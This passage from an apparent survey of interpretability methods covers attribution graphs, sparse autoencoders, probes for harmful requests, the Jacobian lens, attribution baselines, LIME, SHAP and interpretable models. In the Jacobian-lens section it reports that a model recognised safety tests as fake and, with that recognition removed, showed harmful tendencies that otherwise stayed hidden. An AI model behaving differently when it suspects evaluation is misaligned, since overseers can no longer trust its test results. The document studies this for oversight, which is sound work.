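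Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software prunes it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Pruning usually removes about nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors. For one prompt, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and 0.58 for the smallest graph, which had 27.

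Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. The simple diagrams in the two papers show these groups rather than individual features, so the diagrams depend on the researchers' judgement.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

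In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut that operates alongside the two steps.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values, a stronger change than switching them off. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. After the features that promote capitals were suppressed, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

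In the most convincing test, the researchers used a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied a memorised answer, replacing them should not have produced California's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. However, some of the agreement between features was automatic, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

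### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successful cases, and even in these, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model did. When a graph works, a trained researcher can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, although testing that picture may take longer.

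Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features marking B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because this depended on attention patterns that the method copies without explaining.

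Error terms can also hide how a model reached its response. When the researchers used deliberately garbled spelling to ask for malicious software, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

Another problem is that attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a feature may matter because it is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which its features for famous people suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

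The features may be too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to split such features further, although they reconstructed the model more accurately.

The graphs have reasonable but limited predictive power. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers.

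An addition problem gave similarly mixed results. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is consistent with adding 9 to itself to get a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

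### Convincing labels for untrained networks

Attribution graphs depend on correctly identified and labelled features. A common way to score a label is to give it to a language model with passages in which some tokens are highlighted, then ask the model whether those tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high automated interpretability scores show that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random copies scored similarly to features from the trained models.

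A network with random weights still tends to give a word a similar vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels' scores fell almost to chance. A high score therefore shows that a label matches the feature's activations, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

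Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while the features of random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing any score with the score for a random copy of the model.

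People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they got several addition features wrong after looking only at example texts. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They discovered this because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers can't test every possible input for a feature that seems to concern refusals or dishonesty.

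### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a low reconstruction error shows that an autoencoder has found the right features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

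When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, and one found only 3 out of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Missing the rare features is a particular problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

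The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some of the weights at random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

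The random versions could still learn a good deal, though, because each left either the encoder or the decoder free to adapt. In the version closest to full training, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the table shows that these tests barely distinguish full training from very restricted training, not that trained features are meaningless. Good results on the tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

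### Google DeepMind's practical test

Autoencoders might be useful even if their features are imperfect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Some requests included jailbreaks, additions meant to get round a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a question about how many words a harmful request contained.

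The researchers compared autoencoder features with a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. They thought a few meaningful features might work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than the probe, which could pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples, and a combination of about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

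Probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The reconstructions had apparently lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders at detecting concepts. The same team suggests in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

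Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental research on autoencoders after these and other disappointing results. They didn't consider any single result decisive, and they didn't think the method was useless. For example, autoencoder features had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws in data.

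The best reply is that attribution graphs can help researchers discover mechanisms they didn't know to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to choose what to look for in advance. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and that their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. For example, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, it activated features for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

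This is a good reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but it doesn't counter the negative results on detection. A linear probe is currently the better choice for a known problem such as harmful requests. When the problem is unknown, researchers can use features and graphs to find possible explanations, which they then need to test in the original model. Finding nothing is much less informative, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism.

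### Reading activations as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic that doesn't require training a dictionary. The lens translates an activation vector into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, immediately or later.

For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation vector would change the model's final vector at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The scores for an activation vector h are then

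lens(h) = softmax(output weights · normalised(J · h))

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging is important because in a single prompt the same vector might promote a word for reasons peculiar to that context.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that otherwise stayed hidden.

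The lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction, so each direction already has a label and no second model has to write one. Readers still have to interpret these labels, since "fake" might refer to the test or to something in the story the model is reading. Removing directions provides stronger evidence, but, as with the deletion tests on BERT, this depends on showing that removing other comparable directions does not have the same effect.

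Gurnee and colleagues use the term "workspace" for the representations that the lens identifies, by analogy with a theory of conscious access in the brain. When they suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says that the findings don't show whether Claude has such experiences.

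The lens is limited because most of a model's features lie outside the workspace. It can also miss concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Because it averages over contexts, it may overlook a representation that affects the output only in unusual circumstances.

### Who can use these tools

Anyone with a web browser can use Neuronpedia to search more than 50 million features and other directions, test them on their own text and steer some of the models they come from. The features include some for Google's Gemma 3 27B, from a set of dictionaries called Gemma Scope 2, and some for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Programmers can also retrieve the data automatically.

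Neuronpedia's pages are based on different amounts of text. For one Llama feature, it used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens, compared with 122 million for the Gemma pages. A feature active on 0.006% of tokens would appear only about 190 times in the smaller sample.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs from popular open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. The library computes and displays the graphs and lets researchers change features to test them. It works only on models that already have trained transcoders, and training a cross-layer transcoder can be expensive.

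The Jacobian lens doesn't need such a dictionary, and Neuronpedia hosts results for some open models. But all these methods require access to a model's internal activations, and the lens and the graphs also require its weights. Outsiders can explore the graphs Anthropic has published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't make new ones because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

Even for an open model, a public dictionary may not suit a particular use. The original Gemma dictionaries were worse at detecting harmful requests than versions Smith and colleagues had trained further on chatbot conversations. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore need to retrain the dictionary too.

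Public tools can also disappear. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a browser for steering Llama 3 8B and described it in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By February 2026, the company had deprecated both the browser and the programming interface. Anyone who relies on a feature as evidence should keep copies of the model, the dictionary and the texts behind the label, so others can repeat the analysis.

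## Explaining a single output: attributions and counterfactuals

Attribution graphs explain a single output of a language model by tracing the internal features that produced it. Most explanations of single outputs relate the output directly to the input, without tracing the steps inside the model. Many need no access to weights or activations, because they only involve running the model on different inputs and recording the results.

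Explaining a single output is a separate task from explaining a representation. A plot might show that applicant C, whom the lender refused, lies among other refused applicants, but not how much C's debt or income contributed to the refusal. An attribution is a number that represents how much one input variable, pixel or word contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different.

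### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A saliency map colours each part of an input, usually each pixel of a photograph, by how much it matters to the output. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the score for a class, such as "goldfinch", with respect to each pixel, and makes the pixels with the largest gradients brightest. Unlike feature visualisation, which uses gradients to change an image, this method leaves the image unchanged.

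Gradients can miss pixels that a network depends on heavily. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a Distill article, explains that a network's score for a class may rise quickly as the image becomes recognisable and then flatten out, which is known as saturation. After that, a tiny change to any pixel barely affects the score, so the gradients are small.

The gradient has a similar limitation in the lender's small model. C has an income of 2.0 and debt of 2.0, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and one missed payment. Before the final S-shaped step, C's score is −2.0, and its gradient is 0.25 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.5 for missed payments. The whole gradient comes from unit 2. Unit 1 links income to the score more strongly, but its output is zero for C and stays zero after any tiny change to the inputs, so the gradient leaves it out.

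*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The method needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of variable i = (value of i − baseline value of i) × average gradient for i along the line

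The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets users check the calculation. Software approximates the average from a limited number of points, and if the sum is wrong, the software needs to use more points.

Let the baseline for C be applicant A, whom the lender approved with a score of 0.7. A has an income of 4.0, debt of 1.0 and one missed payment. Unit 1 is active for the first two thirds of the line from A to C, so the gradients along that line average 0.65 for income and −1.4 for debt.

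| Input variable | Change from A to C | Attribution with A as baseline | Attribution with zeros as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Debt | +1.0 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −2.7 | −2.0 |

Both columns satisfy completeness, but C's income counts against C in comparison with A and in C's favour in comparison with someone who has no income, debt or missed payments. The missed payment gets no attribution in the comparison with A because A has one too, although removing it would slightly raise C's probability of repayment.

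The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths also give attributions with the correct total, but may divide it differently. They can also violate symmetry, the rule that two interchangeable variables with the same values should get the same attribution.

Supporters of integrated gradients have tried to show that it is the only method that satisfies a list of such rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and gives new lists of rules that only integrated gradients satisfies. One such rule, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains it, is that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius should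 not change the attributions. But these rules assume the baseline has already been chosen, so they can't help a lender decide whether to compare C with A or with zeros.

### Distill's article on baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examined the choice of baseline for Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs. With a black baseline, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, even when they form the body of a killer whale. Any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour.

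The article also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline were 0 for every variable, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

The article discusses several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The image as different as possible from the original | It still contains a lot of information about the original |
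| A blurred copy of the original | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little attribution |
| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get little or no attribution |
| Many training images, with the attributions averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

To compare baselines, the researchers removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. Training images and random noise did better than most other baselines. But the software has to replace the removed pixels with something, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the replacement was also a blur. The results therefore depend on the choice of replacement, which is much like the choice of baseline that the test was meant to settle.

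Removing pixels also creates images unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels mattered. One alternative is to retrain the network on images without those pixels, but this can make a correct attribution look wrong. If the original model uses only one of two closely related variables, a model retrained without it can switch to the other and perform just as well.

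The article reached no conclusion about which baseline is best. For decisions about people, there may be no general answer, because the baseline determines whom the explanation compares them with.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, doesn't need gradients. It approximates the model near one input with a much simpler one:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
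2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the outputs and report its coefficients.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the aim as finding the simple model g that minimises

the sum of closeness × (model's output − g's output)² over the copies + complexity of g

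LIME usually measures complexity by the number of input variables with coefficients other than zero, so the penalty favours short explanations.

LIME's result depends on how far the copies spread. Suppose the copies of C differ only in income. If none of them has an income more than £10,000 above C's, unit 1 stays at zero and LIME estimates that each extra £10,000 adds 0.25 to the score. Above that level, unit 1 becomes active and each extra £10,000 adds 0.85, so including copies with higher incomes raises LIME's estimate. The estimate from the narrower spread is accurate for small changes in income, but C would need a large change to get the loan.

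### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's joint gain among its members. For a model, the members are the input variables and the gain is the difference between the output and a baseline. With n input variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of variables that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. v(S) is the output when the variables in S have the person's values and the others have baseline values. The formula amounts to changing the variables from their baseline values to the person's, one at a time, and averaging the effect of changing i over all possible orders.

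Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values in their method SHAP and proved that only one solution in a broad class of attribution methods has a set of desirable properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values combine: the values add up to the full difference, interchangeable variables get equal values, irrelevant variables get zero, and when a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

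For a linear model with average values as the baseline, each variable's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If a model deducts 2 points for every £1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes £9,000 when the average is £5,000, debt's Shapley value is −8 points.

Shapley values are harder to compute for other models, because twenty input variables form more than a million groups. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SHAP approximates the values by assuming, among other things, that the input variables are independent.

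That assumption matters when variables are correlated. For example, a model might give people with high incomes a score of 70 and people with low incomes 30, and ignore postcodes. Half of the applicants have low incomes and live in the north of the city, and the other half have high incomes and live in the south. A northern applicant with a low income scores 20 points below the average of 50.

If the software fills in a missing income with values from all applicants, income gets an attribution of −20 and postcode gets 0. If it uses only applicants from the same area, the postcode reveals the income, and each variable gets −10. An auditor could easily mistake the second result for evidence that the model uses postcodes. SHAP normally uses the first method, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, but the auditor should check which one produced the results.

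Many tools also average the sizes of these attributions over many people to rank the input variables for the whole model. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls such rankings makeshift, because the underlying methods were not designed to give an overall view. For example, a variable that lowers every applicant's score by 10 points gets the same average as one that raises half of the scores by 10 points and lowers the rest by 10.

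### One refusal and three complaints

Suppose the lender now uses a simpler model with two yes-or-no input variables. It approves anyone who scores at least 50.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 70 | 40 |
| Unsteady income | 30 | 20 |

Applicant F has an unsteady income and high debt, scores 20 and gets a refusal. To compare F with someone who scores 70, the Shapley calculation changes the two variables in both possible orders:

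| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 → 30, or −40 | 30 → 20, or −10 |
| Debt, then income | 40 → 20, or −20 | 70 → 40, or −30 |
| Average | −30 | −20 |

If we now compare F with someone who scores 30 because they have low debt but an unsteady income, income gets 0 because it is the same for both people, and debt gets −10.

The counterfactual explanation differs from both. F would need a steady income and low debt to get the loan, because a steady income alone would raise F's score to only 40, and low debt alone would raise it to only 30.

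All three explanations are correct, but each would encourage F to make a different complaint:

| Explanation | Complaint it supports | F's score if the lender corrects only that |
|---|---|---|
| Income cost 30 points and debt 20 | The lender recorded my income wrongly, or is too harsh on irregular work | 40, if the record was wrong |
| Debt cost 10 points and income nothing | The lender recorded my debt wrongly | 30 |
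| Both would have had to change | The rules are too strict, since either problem alone leads to a refusal | Depends on the new rules |

F could prove that the lender had recorded the income wrongly, and so remove the largest attribution, but still not get the loan. A lender that wanted to discourage complaints about its treatment of irregular work could choose the baseline of 30 and truthfully tell F that income had contributed nothing.

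That baseline is a poor choice here because the person who scores 30 was also refused. The comparison explains why F scored lower than another refused applicant, but F wants to know why the lender refused the loan. An approved applicant is a better baseline for that question. F still needs to know who that applicant is, and the attributions alone don't show this.

Counterfactuals don't require a choice of baseline, but they often require choosing which of several possible changes to report. With the earlier model, the lender would approve C if C's debt fell from £20,000 to £1,000, or if C's income rose from £20,000 to about £56,000. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people need the change that is easiest for them, and that a lender rarely knows which one that is. The person may not know either, since a pay rise could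 be harder to get than expected.

### The What-If Tool and the Learning Interpretability Tool

Google's What-If Tool lets people try such changes without writing code. Users load a model and a dataset, edit the values of one example and run the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) gives sample questions about a loan, such as whether a woman would have received it if she were a man. The tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An independent catalogue entry, *What-If Tool*, lists Shapley values and gradient-based explanations among the types it supports.

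The tool can also find the most similar example that received a different prediction. To measure similarity, it divides the difference between two people on each numerical variable by that variable's standard deviation, a measure of its spread in the data. It then either adds up the results or takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

This choice can change the explanation. Suppose the standard deviations in the lender's data are 2.0 for income, 1.0 for debt and 1.2 for missed payments. The lender approved both A and B, and B has an income of 3.4, debt of 1.3 and no missed payments.

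| Distance from C | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| Square root of summed squares | 1.41 | 1.29 |

The tool adds the differences by default, so it would show applicant A, who also missed a payment, to C. With the other setting, it would show B instead, and C might conclude that the missed payment was part of the problem.

Wexler and colleagues tested the tool on census data with a neural network that predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. One person had reported capital gains of $3,411, and the network gave a probability of 0.336 that this person was in the higher income group. Raising the gains to $20,000 increased the probability to 0.991. But the most similar person whom the network placed in the higher group had no capital gains. A plot of the network's output for different amounts explained both results by showing that the network had learned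 to treat small gains, but not large ones or none, as a sign of low income.

These plots also helped a researcher at a large technology company find a bug. The researcher expected one input variable to matter a great deal, but its plot was flat for every example because the code was not passing the variable to the model. The bug had gone unnoticed for some time, so this is good evidence that the tool helps developers.

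The evidence that it helps anyone else is much weaker. The team first had journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, but found that users needed a trained model, a data set and some experience of machine learning, none of which C has.

Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, presented a similar browser-based tool, LIT, for models that process text. It combines explanations of single outputs with statistics for whole data sets and can generate altered examples. A developer could check whether changing "he" to "she" changes a model's answer, and look at a saliency map that colours each word by its attribution. Google later renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool and added support for images and tables, which PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* describes as preliminary. (PAIR is Google's People + AI Research group.)

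Both tools are still available, but the What-If Tool seems to be largely inactive. In March 2025, the software-tracking site RepositoryStats listed the tool's latest release as a version from October 2021. Ecosyste.ms, a similar site, recorded the last change to its code in September 2024. LIT has been updated more recently. Version 1.3, released in October 2024 (SourceForge, 2024), added support for large language models such as Gemini and Llama. In April 2026, the newest version on PAIR's list of releases was 1.3.1. Google now recommends LIT to developers for debugging prompts.

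### Testing explanations on randomised models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains it should change.

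| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at the last layer that keeps the image's layout | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | The map barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the maps from GradCAM and guided backpropagation | The map barely changed |
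| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the average gradient by the difference from the baseline | The map looked similar, but the signs changed |

The result for integrated gradients shows why people shouldn't judge these maps by eye. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. With a black baseline, the method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the outline can survive even if the gradients have become meaningless. When the researchers included the signs of the attributions, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost immediately, but many displays show only the sizes.

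In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks could memorise the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A viewer who already knows that a photograph contains a bird will find the outline of a bird convincing, whether or not that outline depends on the network.

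Later work disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. The researchers built images containing several objects and trained models to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a clearly different map for a random model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a case where a method failed although it was working properly. The researchers scattered noise across images of digits, and the noise revealed the correct answer. The maps for an accurate network then looked just like those for a random one.

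So failing the test on one task doesn't make a method useless on every task. Passing is weak evidence too, because a method that coloured pixels in an arbitrary pattern determined by the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image classifier that its designers had made easier to interpret. Its maps changed greatly when they randomised the weights. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

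A better test uses a model whose reasoning the researchers already know. For the Distill article, they altered images of digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct digit, then trained a network that was more than 99% accurate. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector highlighted the digit, as a person would expect, but integrated gradients averaged over many training images correctly highlighted the corner.

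### Explanations that hide bias

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to mislead the person reading the explanation. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. They built such models using three real data sets, covering defendants in Florida, crime in US communities and loan applicants in Germany. The models based every decision on race, or on gender in the German case, but the researchers report that standard explanations did not identify these variables as important.

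This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on explanations from the company under investigation, or who has only limited access to its model. Comparing the lender's actual decisions for men and women would still have revealed the discrimination, because they differed sharply. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack, but a defence against one known attack can't guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model makes decisions.

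### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop trying to explain black boxes and build models they can understand directly. Such a model might have a few rules or a short list of points to add up. Her argument has five main premises:

1. A separate explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because otherwise people could use the explanation in its place.
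2. People usually can't tell which explanations are wrong, so they can't fully trust any of them. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten.
3. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs correctly may give the wrong reasons or leave out too much.
4. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
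5. For high-stakes decisions, the extra work of building an interpretable model costs less than using a flawed one.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to methods such as LIME, which replace the model with an approximation. It doesn't apply to the Shapley values and the counterfactual for applicant F, which were exact without reproducing the whole model. F's difficulty was that each explanation left out most of the table of scores. Rudin's solution works well here because F could use the table to work out all three explanations and see that neither change would be enough alone.

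An approximation can predict a model's score well for the wrong reasons, by using different variables from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

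Saliency maps indicate which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same whether they explain the class "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

Most of the disagreement concerns accuracy. Lundberg and Lee motivated SHAP by saying that accuracy and interpretability are in tension, because the most accurate models on large modern data sets are often complex. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, saying it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

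Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If each factor had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error. Anyone reading the three rules can see that they treat young men differently from young women, but can't tell from the rules whether that difference is justified.

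This comparison is limited evidence about complex machine learning, because COMPAS is a black box due to secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on these data. In her team's project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

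Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If many different models, which she calls the Rashomon set, fit a data set about equally well, at least one is probably simple. The argument is plausible for noisy data such as loan defaults, where even the best model makes many mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists or that anyone can find it. Having many such models is also awkward for the people affected, because two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person.

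The case is weaker for images and text, where single pixels and words mean little alone. Rudin gives the example of a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training images. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. Most of these examples come from her own group and date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't show that today's largest models have interpretable equivalents.

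The evidence is strong enough, though, that a lender with a table of incomes and debts should at least try an interpretable model first. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. This would show how much accuracy each lender would lose by using a model its applicants could read.

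## Distill and the evidence on whether people understand models better

A lender that took Rudin's advice could give applicant F a table of scores to read. But people who can read a model may not understand it, and only testing can show whether they do. Researchers have tested members of the public and data scientists, with mostly discouraging results. Distill took on the related problem that researchers had little incentive to explain their work well.

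### What counts as understanding a model

Research on explainable AI, often shortened to XAI, aims to help people understand models. However, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, point out that the field still has no clear definition of "understand". Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining it through human abilities, which has the advantage that researchers can test them. Four abilities matter most for people who inspect or work with models:

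| Ability | A test for a loan officer who uses the lender's model |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Say what it will decide about a new applicant |
| Spotting its errors | Pick out the decisions it got wrong |
| Correcting it | Give a better estimate, or find the fault behind the error |
| Judging when to rely on it | Follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An officer who has memorised the lender's formula could predict every decision but still not notice that a clerk had typed an applicant's debt as £200,000 instead of £20,000.

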